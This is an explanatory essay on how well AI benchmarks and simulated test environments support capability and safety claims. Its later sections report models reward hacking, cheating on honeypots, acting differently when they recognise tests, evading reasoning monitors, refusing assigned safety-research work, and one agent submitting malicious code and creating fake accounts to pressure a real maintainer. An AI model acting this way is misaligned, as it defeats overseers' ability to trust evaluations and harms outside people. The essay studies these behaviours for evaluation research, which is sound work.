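Freiesleben thinks interpretability research is still too fragmentary to support claims about complex capabilities. The results he cites, from 2022 to 2025, concern much narrower things, such as how a model represents Paris or the Golden Gate Bridge, or how it adds numbers.

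Some evidence about processes is easier to get. Cronbach and Meehl recommended watching people take a test, which might show that students lose marks in mathematics because they misread the questions. Messick suggested asking people to think aloud. A language model can also write out its steps, which may reveal an obvious shortcut. But those steps may not match the computation that produced the answer, so they are weaker evidence than an experiment on that computation.

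### Freiesleben's case for the network account

Freiesleben prefers the network account for current research on language models because it lets researchers give "reasoning" a definite meaning without first proving that reasoning exists inside a model. The account is also more practical for AI than for psychology, because researchers can easily run dozens of benchmarks on the same language model, while few people would sit dozens of long tests.

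Freiesleben's main objection to the causal account is that nobody has made clear what it would mean for a language model to possess reasoning, as opposed to behaving as people do when they reason. A defender could answer that if the attribute does not exist, no test measures it, and people should stop claiming otherwise. Freiesleben finds this too restrictive, because words for capabilities help people describe and predict what language models do. But a word can be useful for prediction without naming what a test measures. The defender can accept that the tax firm can use the scores and still say that nobody knows whether they measure reasoning. Parker gave a similar reply about climate models, attributing the difficulty of showing that a model was adequate to the state of the evidence rather than to her definition.

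Another option is to identify the capability with the behaviour. *Large language model psychometrics* (Ye, Jin and colleagues, 2025) defines a construct in a language model as a systematic pattern of responses and makes no claim about an underlying psychological state. Freiesleben points out that this gives up the causal account. Success on one kind of task may correlate with success on another but does not cause it, so only a network of correlations remains.

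He objects that Messick and Kane's account covers so much, including the ethics of using a test, that it becomes hard to tell where anyone has established construct validity. He also objects that it gives little help in deciding what reasoning is. The second objection is fair, since a researcher could fill in every row of the table above and still have only a vague idea of the capability in the fourth row. But Kane accepts that theoretical constructs usually need a network, and a researcher can include one among the assumptions A, as Freiesleben and Zezulka allow when they discuss language models. The argument account is therefore incomplete for a construct like reasoning, which is a good reason to add a network to it but not to replace it.

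The network account also has critics, including Borsboom and colleagues, who doubted that a network could identify many psychological terms unambiguously and held that correlations are never enough, however large. Freiesleben replies that richer networks would help with the ambiguity. He also argues that if a real capability does cause the scores, it should produce systematic correlations, so a benchmark has to show them in any case. If no such capability exists, he thinks the correlations still partly justify using human words for what language models do.

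The first part of this reply makes the correlations necessary but not sufficient. The second part is less convincing. Freiesleben himself notes that people who hear that a language model can reason draw broad conclusions about how it will behave. Correlations among existing benchmarks support those conclusions only for tasks and models like those already tested. An engineer with an unfamiliar problem needs a reason to expect the pattern to continue, and a common cause inside the model would provide one.

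Using a theory of human abilities also raises the question of whether a construct means the same thing in a language model as in a person, which Ye and colleagues call construct equivalence. Freiesleben would start with the human theory because users already understand the word "reasoning" from talking about people. He accepts that the network for language models may differ from the human one. But the more researchers revise it to fit language models, the less "reasoning" in the revised theory will match what users take the word to mean.

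So the network account is the best of the three for planning research today, because researchers can use it to decide which benchmarks to build and which results should worry them. It is weaker as a final standard for whether a particular language model can reason, because a model that gets its answers by some means other than reasoning could fit the same network.

### Tests are not simulation models

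This dispute resembles the one over when a simulation is valid. Borsboom and colleagues, like modellers who require the right causal mechanism, do not accept good results alone, because those results might have the wrong cause. Messick and Kane are closer to Rykiel and Parker, who judge a model only for a stated use. The network account resembles pattern-oriented modelling, in which ecologists use several observed patterns to rule out mechanisms, though more than one often remains.

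The comparison fails in one important respect. A simulation model represents its target system, so it makes sense to ask whether its parts correspond to the target's, but a test is an instrument and does not have to resemble what it measures. Cronbach and Meehl note that a column of mercury does not look like a measure of heat. People came to trust it because its readings roughly agreed with what felt hot, different observers got the same reading, and samples of the same material melted at nearly the same reading. By the time physicists explained why mercury expands, the thermometer had become a better guide to temperature than the sense of touch people had first used to check it.

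A critic therefore cannot show that a benchmark of number puzzles fails to measure reasoning just by pointing out that the puzzles look nothing like a lawyer's work. That would be a good objection if the makers had claimed that the puzzles were a sample of legal work. Conversely, a benchmark of realistic legal cases might not measure reasoning at all if the language model had read the judgments during training.

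The relevant mechanism is in the language model, not in the test. The claim "this language model can reason" is ordinarily understood to be about the process that produces the model's answers. That process need not be the same as in a human brain, just as mercury and electronic thermometers can both measure temperature in different ways. But it has to be reasoning of some kind rather than, for example, the recall of stored solutions.

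The wildlife agency could keep using Model B for hunting quotas after the fawn count showed that its mechanism was wrong, because the agency could forecast the herd without claiming to know why deer die. Similarly, a company can claim only that its language model solves a certain kind of problem 90 per cent of the time. But if the company advertises that the model can reason, it is also claiming something about what causes that success, and the success rate alone cannot support that claim.

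## How well AI benchmarks support claims about capability

Companies usually base claims such as "this model can reason" on published benchmarks. Whether a benchmark can support the claim depends partly on how carefully its makers defined and checked what it measures.

### A review of 445 benchmarks

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models in *Measuring what Matters*. They started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, and a keyword search reduced these to 2,189. A language model then screened out plainly irrelevant papers, and 29 expert reviewers made the final selection. For each benchmark, a reviewer answered 21 questions about what its makers wanted to measure, the tasks and scoring they used, and the claims they based on the results.

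The makers of 78.2 per cent of the benchmarks define the phenomenon they mean to measure. But 47.8 per cent of those definitions are contested, as often happens with concepts like "harmlessness". About 41 per cent of all the benchmarks therefore have a widely accepted definition. A contested definition is still better than none, because readers can see which meaning the makers chose.

Of the papers, 53.4 per cent give some evidence of construct validity. This standard is easy to meet, since it includes papers that merely suggest that their design captures what users want. Only 35.2 per cent compare their results with other benchmarks of similar phenomena, which is the least that a network of predictions would require.

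Only 16.0 per cent of the benchmarks use uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Suppose one model solves 90 of 100 problems and another solves 85. If the weaker model fails the same ten problems as the stronger one and five more, the models disagree on five problems, and equally good models would show all five disagreements in the same direction about 6 per cent of the time. If the two models fail entirely different problems, they disagree on 25, and equally good models would have scores at least five problems apart about 42 per cent of the time. The totals are the same in both cases, which is one reason to publish the result for every problem, as *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) recommends.

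The reviewers did not always agree. Two of them independently assessed 46 of the papers, and their average agreement, measured by a statistic called kappa, was 0.524:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

For a yes-or-no question, where chance agreement is 50 per cent, this means they gave the same answer about 76 per cent of the time. Differences of a few points between the figures therefore mean little, though errors of this size are very unlikely to have reduced a majority to 16 per cent. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies release without formal peer review.

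A benchmark may measure what its makers claim even if they justify it poorly, and careful justification doesn't guarantee that it will keep doing so. Bean and colleagues judge GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics problems, to be generally valid for measuring performance on such problems. However, models do significantly worse on newly written problems of the same kind. This is probably due to training-data contamination, where the test problems or very similar ones appear in the training data.

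### Separating capability from size

In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) tried to estimate the capabilities behind many benchmark scores at once, instead of checking benchmarks one by one. Researchers already had two ways to do this.

Factor analysis, which psychologists developed for human tests, treats each score as a weighted sum of a few hidden capabilities plus an error specific to the test. It identifies these capabilities by finding tests whose scores rise and fall together. This can mislead with language models, because larger models tend to do better on almost everything. One analysis of 591 models found that a single factor accounted for 65.6 per cent of the variation in scores, and compared it to general intelligence. Kearns suspects that such factors mostly reflect model size.

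Scaling laws predict a model's scores from its size. A more recent version compresses a model's scores on several benchmarks into a few numbers and uses those to predict its performance on other tasks. But the compression assumes that the scores contain no errors peculiar to one test, such as points lost because of an awkward answer format.

Kearns's "structured capabilities model" combines the two. In simplified form:

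capability = weight × log(number of parameters) + remainder

score on a test = loading × capability + error for that test

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a language model, and a test's loading is how strongly it depends on the capability. Suppose two language models have 7 billion parameters each, but one does better on every logic test. A law based only on size would predict the same scores for both. Factor analysis would attribute the better model's scores to stronger logic ability, but it might do the same for a model ten times larger that scores well only because of its size. In the structured model, size accounts for the advantage that larger models normally have, and the remainder captures the difference between the two smaller ones. If one of them fails a single oddly worded test, the structured model treats that failure as error.

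Kearns fitted the model to the scores of 4,395 openly available language models on 19 multiple-choice tests, including logic puzzles and sarcasm detection. The model did better than factor analysis on measures that reward a good fit with few assumptions, and the dominant factor disappeared. It also predicted scores on tests left out of the fitting more accurately than the scaling-law method.

This is good evidence for taking size into account, but limited evidence about named capabilities. All 19 tests came from one collection and had the same format, so predicting one from the others is much easier than predicting performance at work. Many of the language models may also be closely related. When the earlier researchers removed redundant entries from the same public leaderboard, only 591 of 3,862 models remained. In that study, size explained only a quarter of the variation in the general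 factor, so the factor may have reflected something besides size, such as the amount or quality of training data. The statistics also do not show whether a factor deserves a name such as "reasoning".

### Does passing the tests predict acceptance?

*When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* (Reynolds, 2026) describes a framework by Salaudeen and colleagues (2025) that matches evidence to particular claims and allows for claims made by people who did not build the benchmark. The framework suits SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, because people have used its scores to support very different claims.

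OpenAI published SWE-bench Verified in August 2024. Its 500 problems come from 12 open-source Python projects. Each problem is based on a reported issue, usually a fault, for which the project's maintainers had accepted a fix. The AI system gets the report and the code from before the fix, and writes its own change. The change must pass a set of automated tests that the system has not seen. Some check that the issue is resolved, and others check that the rest of the code still works.

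The first claim is that passing the tests predicts that a maintainer would accept the change. Rykiel's three requirements are a purpose, a criterion and a context. The purpose here is to let a software team predict a maintainer's decision from the tests alone. For the criterion, the team might decide beforehand that maintainers must accept passing changes at least 90 per cent as often as they accept changes by human contributors. The context is established Python projects, small repairs, and an AI system that gets one attempt and no feedback.

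METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI systems, tested this claim. Four maintainers from three of the projects reviewed 296 changes written by five AI models from 2024 and 2025, without being told who wrote them. Of these, 265 had passed the tests. The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human changes and accepted 68 per cent, although their projects had accepted all of them years earlier. METR therefore divided the models' acceptance rates by 0.68. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed.

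The adjustment is uncertain because it rests on only 47 changes. The true acceptance rate for human changes could be about 54 to 80 per cent. An adjusted rate of one half comes from dividing an unadjusted rate of 34 per cent by 0.68, and dividing by 0.54 instead gives 63 per cent. Passing the tests is therefore well short of the team's standard even on the assumption most favourable to the benchmark.

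Besides objecting to style, reviewers found that some changes did not solve the reported problem and others broke other parts of the code, although they had passed every test. METR does not conclude that the models were incapable of acceptable work, since human contributors normally get comments and try again, and better instructions might have prevented many of the rejections. Newer models may also do better. But the claim was about the changes as submitted, and it does not hold for the models tested.

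### Tests that reject correct work

If the tests reject correct solutions, a team would also be wrong to discard every change that fails them. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem and found serious flaws in 59.4 per cent of them. In one problem, the tests looked for a function called "get_annotation", a name that the problem description never mentioned, so a programmer who solved the problem but gave the function another name would fail. In another, the tests checked the fixes for three separate faults, but the system received a description of only one.

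Other estimates are much lower. METR checked changes that had failed the tests on 27 issues and found that the tests had rejected valid work on only one. Epoch AI, a research organization, once estimated that 5 to 10 per cent of the problems were flawed, though its *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

Part of the disagreement comes from how the researchers chose their cases. OpenAI picked problems that a strong model kept failing, where bad tests are likely. The flawed problems it found make up about 16 per cent of the whole benchmark if the problems outside the audit were sound. Finding one such issue in a sample of 27 is compatible with a true rate as high as 19 per cent. METR also asked whether a maintainer would accept the change, a stricter standard than whether it works.

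OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro. The best models' pass rate on SWE-bench Pro rose from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months. OpenAI later withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, after a similar audit estimated that about 30 per cent of the newer benchmark's problems were broken. Some of the broken problems had tests so weak that incomplete solutions could pass. If all of them had instead rejected correct solutions, a system without inside knowledge could hardly have scored above 70 per cent.

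### Criteria written by maintainers

*Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark from Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin. Maintainers of 36 open-source projects wrote the tasks and decided what would stop them accepting a solution. A solution that breaks any of these "blocking" rules scores zero. Otherwise, its score depends on how many criteria it meets, weighted by importance. A language model judges matters such as readability, and can adapt the tests when a correct solution uses a different function name. Tests written by the system being evaluated must also fail on the original code, which shows that they detect the problem.

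In one task, the system has to create a single function for printing warnings and use it throughout a program. Claude Opus 4.8 repeatedly used the new function for the first line of a long warning and printed the remaining lines the old way. The program behaves correctly, but if someone later changes the function to send warnings to a file, only the first line of each long warning will go there. The code would pass ordinary tests but fails the maintainer's criteria.

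Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released in October, draws on more projects and adds new kinds of work, such as fixing security flaws and making programs faster. Its reference solutions change, on average, 67 per cent more files and 89 per cent more lines of code than those in version 1.1. Claude Opus 5.5 had the best score in Cognition's comparison, at 45.5 per cent.

A score of 45.5 does not mean that maintainers would accept 45.5 per cent of the system's solutions. A system scores 45 if half of its solutions avoid every blocking fault and earn 90 per cent of the available points, or if 90 per cent of them avoid blocking faults and earn half of the points. A team that wants to predict acceptance needs the pass rate as well as the score.

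FrontierCode's design makes it a more promising predictor of acceptance than SWE-bench Verified. The decisive test would be to give passing solutions to maintainers without telling them where the solutions came from, but neither of Cognition's announcements reports such a test. METR's 68 per cent is a reason to run one, because it suggests that one maintainer's criteria may not predict another's decision, or even the same project's decision a few years later. The language model that judges code quality needs a similar check against human judges. Caban (2026), in *Measurement Without Validity*, found that 26 of 55 papers on evaluating AI agents reported no chance-corrected measure of agreement between judges.

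Outsiders cannot easily do this work because Cognition keeps the tasks private to prevent contamination. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* page labels that version "Not enough info". Cognition could let a few independent maintainers review a sample of solutions without publishing the tasks.

### What a claim about ability would need

Nobody can test the more ambitious claim, that a system has software engineering ability, without first defining that ability. Software engineers fix bugs, but they also design new programs, close security holes and review each other's work. In METR's sample of SWE-bench Verified, the human solutions changed about 17 lines of code on average.

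*A Framework for Generating Valid Context-Specific Benchmarks through Expert Guidance* (Truong, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to measure gaps in a benchmark's coverage, developed for a benchmark of chatbots used by school social workers. In its simplest form, coverage is the share of relevant kinds of case for which a benchmark has enough examples. If software engineering meant repairing faults, closing security holes and speeding up programs in each of three languages, including Python, there would be nine kinds of case, and a benchmark of only Python repairs would cover one of the nine.

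Researchers would then have to rule out memorization. The problems and solutions in SWE-bench Verified are public, and many developers train their models on the projects the problems come from. To look for memorization, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models from different companies about each problem for up to 15 turns. All three reproduced the original solution or exact wording from the problem for at least some problems. Gemini 3 Flash did so when given only a problem's ID. In a separate case, GPT-5.2's written reasoning mentioned an option that the tests required but the problem description did not, and correctly named the later version of the software that introduced it.

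These probes show that the models had been trained on some of the material, but not how much of their scores came from memorization. GPT-5 had access to the solutions when it generated its questions, so the questions could have contained hints, although OpenAI used another model to check for that. A model that has memorized a solution can also still be able to solve the problem without it.

Altered tasks would help separate memory from problem-solving ability. In one of the benchmark's problems, a username rule wrongly accepts names that end in a line break, and the published solution changes the end of the rule. A researcher could rewrite the task so that a line break is acceptable at the end but not at the beginning. A system that repeats the published solution would then fail. Suppose a system solves 80 of 100 original problems but only 50 of the altered ones, while human engineers new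 to the projects solve 80 and 78. Since the altered problems are hardly more difficult for people, memory would be a likely explanation for much of the system's original score.

Researchers should also test a system that does nothing, because it can pass some tasks. Caban cites an analysis of ten agent benchmarks in which such a system passed 38 per cent of the airline booking tasks. Seven of the ten benchmarks had flaws in their tasks.

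Memorization affects the two claims differently. A remembered solution is no evidence for the claim about ability. A maintainer would probably still accept such a solution, since the project has already accepted it, so a contaminated benchmark may make passing changes look more acceptable than they will be when the system faces a new fault.

The last kind of evidence is a set of relations with other tests that researchers predicted in advance. Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) compares the company's own coding model with others on four coding benchmarks. These are the scores of three of the models, in per cent:

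| Benchmark | SWE-2 | Fable 5.1 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierCode 1.1 (main set) | 50.0 | 50.9 | 53.3 |
| DeepSWE 1.1 | 73.0 | 67.4 | 74.1 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 92.8 | 91.4 | 89.9 |
| Terminal-Bench 4 | 27.3 | 55.8 | 57.9 |

SWE-2 matches Fable 5.1 on FrontierCode and beats it on two other benchmarks, but scores only half as high on Terminal-Bench 4. This exception doesn't show in the overall correlation between FrontierCode and Terminal-Bench 4 scores, which is about 0.86 across the seven models in Cognition's comparison.

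One possible explanation is that Terminal-Bench 4 requires skills that the other benchmarks do not. Another is that SWE-2's training suited the other three especially well. After seeing the scores, anyone can choose the explanation that lets them keep the claim they favour. If researchers had predicted before testing that software engineering ability would lead to similar results on both benchmarks, SWE-2's scores would count against either that prediction or the claim that one of the benchmarks measures the ability.

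Contamination and narrow coverage in SWE-bench Verified are enough to leave the claim about ability unsupported. The systems may still have the ability, just as a student who saw the exam in advance may still know the subject.

### Two legal studies that do not join

A company might try to fill these gaps by combining a benchmark with a separate study of its own work. Reynolds argues that this can fail even when both are sound:

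Warr(C₁) ∧ Warr(C₂) ⇏ Warr(C₂ ∘ C₁)

In words, good evidence for one inference and good evidence for another do not guarantee good evidence for the two joined together.

Suppose a language model correctly answers 90 per cent of the legal questions in a benchmark that supplies the relevant texts. A law firm uses a product built on the model, which searches a database and drafts memos. In a separate study, the firm's lawyers catch 99 per cent of the invented citations in these drafts. These results do not show that the final memos are reliable, because the product could also miss a controlling case, one that the court would have to follow, in 20 per cent of the drafts. The benchmark does not test searching, and the lawyers check only the citations already in the drafts, so a fifth of the final memos would be seriously defective even though both results are accurate.

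Companies advertised legal research tools as free of "hallucinations" (invented content) because the tools searched reliable databases. As Reynolds recounts, Magesh and colleagues later tested tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters and found hallucinations in more than 17 per cent of queries for each. The Thomson Reuters tool also gave incomplete answers to more than 60 per cent of queries.

Reynolds finds such gaps by comparing where one study ends with where the next begins. The two must have the same system, kinds of case, working conditions, outcome and period, or someone must supply evidence connecting them. In the law firm's case, the benchmark counted a model's correct answers, while the firm's study counted citations invented by a product built on that model. Describing both as studies of "legal work" hides these differences.

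Even a perfect match between a benchmark and the real task may not be enough to support a claim about capability. Suppose a high-scoring product and a low-scoring one each draft 100 memos, and lawyers review them all. The lawyers catch 90 per cent of the defective drafts overall, but the high-scoring product's errors are mostly omissions, which are harder to spot.

| | High-scoring product | Low-scoring product |
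|---|---|---|
| Defective drafts | 10 | 50 |
| Share the lawyers catch | 60% | 96% |
| Defects left, using the 90% average | 1 | 5 |
| Defects really left | 4 | 2 |

The benchmark correctly predicts which product writes fewer defective drafts, and the lawyers' average is also correct. But a firm that multiplied the two results would choose the product that leaves it with more defective memos.

METR's study avoids the first kind of gap because the same changes went through both the tests and the maintainers' review. A company applying the result to its own private code also has to assume that the result carries over, since its code, reviewers and AI system may all differ from those in the study.

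The law firm can sometimes skip the benchmark. Reynolds imagines an employment-law group in Ontario that wants memos only on whether a termination clause is enforceable and how much notice an employee should get. The group could use the complete product to draft memos for its own requests, then count the defects before and after lawyers review them. A good result would support using the product for those requests, even if nobody knew whether the underlying model can reason about law.

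### Ranking and forecasting without a named ability

The law firm's local study suggests a broader reply to critics of benchmarks. Many people use scores only to choose between systems or forecast progress. For these purposes, a benchmark needs predictive validity but doesn't have to measure a named ability. METR accepts that benchmarks can help compare models, and the ImageNet models kept their ranking when researchers tested them on new photographs.

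The two versions of FrontierCode offer a small test of the reply. Cognition published scores on both for six models:

| Model | Version 1.1 | Version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 24.3% |

The six models make 15 pairs, and 12 of them are in the same order on both versions. In all eight pairs where the models were more than 3 points apart on version 1.1, the higher-scoring model stayed ahead. Three of the seven closer pairs changed places, all involving SWE-2, which fell from third to last. The old scores were therefore a good guide to the order of two models only when the gap between them was large. They also did not predict the size of the gaps on the new version, where SWE-2 was more than 21 points behind Claude Opus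 5.5, compared with less than 5 on the old one.

Both versions come from the same company and use similar methods, so this is an easy test. A buyer usually cares about an outcome outside the benchmark. In METR's study, GPT-5 and two of Anthropic's models each passed the tests on between 60 and 63 of the 95 issues, so a buyer who ranked them by passes would have seen almost no difference. But the maintainers found GPT-5's code quality substantially worse.

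Forecasting raises a similar problem. The scaling-law method that Kearns set out to improve used weaker models' results to predict how stronger ones would do on complex tasks, without naming the abilities involved. This supports the reply for forecasts of benchmark scores. The evidence is less encouraging for forecasts of usefulness. In METR's data, the models' pass rate rose about 10 percentage points a year faster than the rate at which maintainers would accept their changes. That estimate is weak, because the difference shrinks and is no longer statistically significant when the analysis includes only the best model available at each time.

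Such forecasts may also get worse as people rely on them. Once buyers choose systems by their benchmark scores, developers have an incentive to train for the benchmark, and the past relation between scores and useful work may no longer hold. Robert Lucas made the same point about economic policy. A forecaster can guard against this by regularly giving maintainers a sample of new solutions and checking whether a given score still corresponds to the same acceptance rate. This check doesn't require settling what the benchmark measures.

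## Test environments that simulate real use

Many AI systems now work as agents that read files, run programs and send messages on somebody's behalf. An untested agent could do damage in a real company, so evaluators often build a mock company, code repository or inbox and watch what the agent does there. This mock setting is literally a simulation, and its target system is deployment, the agent's real use. The evaluator has to decide which parts of deployment the simulation must reproduce.

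### Building a mock company

Suppose a firm wants to know whether an agent that tidies its file storage would delete documents that the firm's lawyers have ordered it to keep. The evaluator fills a mock server with files, puts the lawyers' notice in one folder, and tells the agent to free some space by the evening. When the agent lists a folder or deletes a file, a program returns what a real server would return. In more open-ended tests, a second language model may make up these responses, because nobody can prepare one for everything an agent might try. Afterwards, a person or another language model reads the record and decides whether the agent deleted anything it should have kept.

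In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues describe tests of this kind by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body. They used four language models as coding assistants inside a simulated AI laboratory to see whether the models would sabotage safety research. They found no confirmed cases of sabotage, but two models from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, often refused to engage with the work. A model that refuses a task has no chance to sabotage it, so those runs are little evidence of whether the models would sabotage the research.

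The mock server has to match the real one only in the features that affect the agent's behaviour, such as the wording of the notice, the deadline, or how long the agent has been working when it finds the notice. The firm's name probably makes no difference. An evaluator can check whether a feature matters by changing it and running the test again. If the agent deletes protected files in 20 runs out of 100 with a deadline and in 1 out of 100 without one, the deadline matters. OpenAI paused internal use of a model built for long tasks because of how the model behaved, and concluded that a useful test should reflect the mix and length of tasks in real deployment. These features are part of what Parker calls the context of use.

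### One clear case or a rate

An evaluator may want to show that a behaviour can occur, or to estimate how often it will. One clear case is enough to show that it can occur, even if the evaluator arranged every detail to provoke it. But the situation must be one that could arise in real use, and the agent must have caused the result. If a fault in the mock server hid the lawyers' notice protecting a file, the deletion of that file would prove nothing about the agent. A hundred runs without a deletion are weaker evidence than one clear case, because the agent might still delete a protected file in another run.

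To estimate a frequency, the evaluator also needs to know how common each kind of situation is:

rate in deployment = sum, over all kinds of task, of (share of real tasks × rate of the behaviour in that kind of task)

Suppose the agent meets a lawyers' notice in 1 of every 1,000 real tasks, and a tenth of the tasks with a notice also have a deadline. In 100,000 tasks, it will meet 10 notices with a deadline and delete protected files in 2 of those cases. It will meet 90 without a deadline and delete protected files in about 1. The real rate is about 3 in 100,000. If every test task has both a notice and a deadline, the measured rate is 20 per cent, almost 7,000 times the real rate. The test is still a good way to find out whether the agent can make this mistake, because an evaluator who sampled real tasks at random would need a little over 100,000 of them for a 95 per cent chance of seeing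 it at least once.

### Replaying real conversations

OpenAI has tried to estimate such rates by starting from real use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took a random sample of ChatGPT conversations with an existing model, cut each one off after a user message, and had a newer model write the next reply. Another language model counted instances of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as deceiving the user about tool use. After the newer model's release, the researchers counted the same kinds of misbehaviour in its real conversations. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases.

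The researchers compared the two methods of prediction in 13 cases where the real rate of a misbehaviour rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. The replays predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them. A set of prompts chosen because earlier models had handled them badly predicted it correctly in only 7, little better than chance. Difficult prompts are useful for finding failures, but they are not a representative sample of what users ask.

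The rates themselves were harder to predict. For GPT-5.4, the replays were more accurate than assuming no change from the previous model for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, but they were no more accurate on average. The worst error was for "calculator hacking", a form of reward hacking (getting credit without doing a task as intended). The replays predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high.

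Williams and colleagues traced most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated environment, including its software tools, and the real one. They calculated that with a perfect environment, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. They also note that errors from the environment and errors from the choice of conversations can partly cancel, as errors did in Mitchell's climate projection. Agents do most of their work through tools, so this method needs better simulated tools before it can give trustworthy rates for agents. The team's early attempts to simulate tools were promising.

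OpenAI acknowledges that outside evaluators generally cannot see real conversations, which are private. When Williams and colleagues tried the method with WildChat, a public collection of conversations, the predictions were weaker but still informative.

### When the agent recognises the test

Evaluation awareness is an AI system's recognition that it is being tested. An agent may behave differently in a situation it believes is a test than in an identical one it believes is real. Groundwater and climate modellers do not have this problem. A borehole can disturb the flow of water, but it does so equally whether a hydrologist drilled it to test a model or to supply a farm.

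The effect on a test depends on how often the agent recognises it and how much its behaviour then changes. If a is the share of runs in which the agent is aware of the test, then:

rate in the test = a × (rate when aware) + (1 − a) × (rate when unaware)

Suppose an agent misbehaves in 1 per cent of runs when it suspects a test and in 10 per cent when it does not. If it suspects a test in 40 per cent of test runs, the evaluator will measure a rate of 6.4 per cent. If it suspects one in only 5 per cent of real tasks, the real rate will be about 9.6 per cent. If suspicion makes no difference to its behaviour, the two rates will be the same however often it suspects a test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) calls this consistency of behaviour "evaluation invariance".

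OpenAI cites work by Needham and others for the observation that more capable models appear to be more aware of their situation. Researchers can look for this awareness in a model's written reasoning or in its internal computations. Anthropic examined the internal computations of Mythos Preview and found that the model suspected a test in about 29 per cent of transcripts without writing anything about it, according to Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules*. An evaluator who read only the written reasoning would have missed these cases.

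For the later Mythos 5.2, Anthropic counted transcripts in which the internal evidence linked awareness of a test to something the model chose to do. The share was 43 per cent, cheema reports, compared with 32 to 36 per cent for three earlier models. The two studies used different measures, so the rise from 29 to 43 per cent may not be a real trend. The second measure does connect awareness with behaviour, but cheema objects that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of whether awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Without that estimate, a reader cannot correct the test results.

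OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the company's safety report on its November models, reports a similar finding. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra, while scoring about the same on most alignment tests, which check whether a model acts as intended. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, infers that future versions will always be aware unless OpenAI changes course. This goes further than the evidence, which shows only that signs of awareness became more frequent. The similar scores are hard to interpret, because the newer model may behave just as the older one did, or it may behave worse in real use and better when it recognises a test. The card also reports that GPT-6.2 Astra was better in some tests at evading monitors that read its reasoning, which makes that reasoning less reliable evidence of whether the model is aware.

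### Telling a model that it is in a test

An evaluator can measure the effect of awareness by telling the model about the test and seeing what changes. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave two of Anthropic's models a "honeypot", a task with a planted opportunity to cheat, and added a line stating that the environment belonged to a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. With the line added, Fable 5.1's cheating rate hardly changed, from 57 to 53 per cent, but Fable 5.2's fell from 34 to 7 per cent.

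The same post reports that Fable 5.2 cheated about a third as often as Opus 5.5, another Anthropic model, on a set of honeypots. Fable 5.2 also cheated on an ordinary coding task whose scoring had accidental flaws, and peralice's impression was that the two models exploited weak scoring about equally often. The work took a couple of days and peralice calls it very tentative, but it suggests that a model can cheat much less on honeypots without becoming more honest elsewhere.

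A larger comparison found the opposite kind of error. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, studied six models on long tasks in which an agent comes across a warning, a restriction or an obstacle. They compared success rates in safety tests with success rates on comparable decisions in production (real use). All six models did worse in the tests. The gap was largest for the models that most often stated a wrong idea of what the test was for.

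Hsu and Arnesen then changed what they told the agents. Telling an agent that it was in a test had no significant effect, but telling it a purpose for the test had a large one, and correct and incorrect purposes moved the results in opposite directions. For example, the file-tidying agent may clear the protected folder to finish sooner if it is told that the test measures speed, but may check every file if it is told that the test measures respect for legal notices.

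The two experiments contradict each other less than they seem to, because peralice's line also hinted at the purpose by mentioning agent behaviour, and the models were different. Together they show that an evaluator cannot assume that awareness always makes a model look safer than it is, or apply the same correction to every test.

### The attack during a British security test

In July 2026, one of UK AISI's tests affected people outside the test. The institute had asked several models to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. To find the limit of what the models could do, it gave them access to the real internet and turned off some safety filters. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports 9 of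 43 runs for its model Mythos 5. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept it. AISI found that the attempt did no real-world harm.

In its August statement, quoted in Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances*, AISI called the behaviour "possible, sustained, and new". The incident is very strong evidence that the behaviour can happen, but the 9 runs out of 43 are not an estimate of how often Mythos 5 would do this at work, because they all come from one challenge with safeguards off. AISI had also set the challenge up wrongly, leaving no apparent solution. According to Cyber Daily, AISI said this pushed the models towards more transgressive methods.

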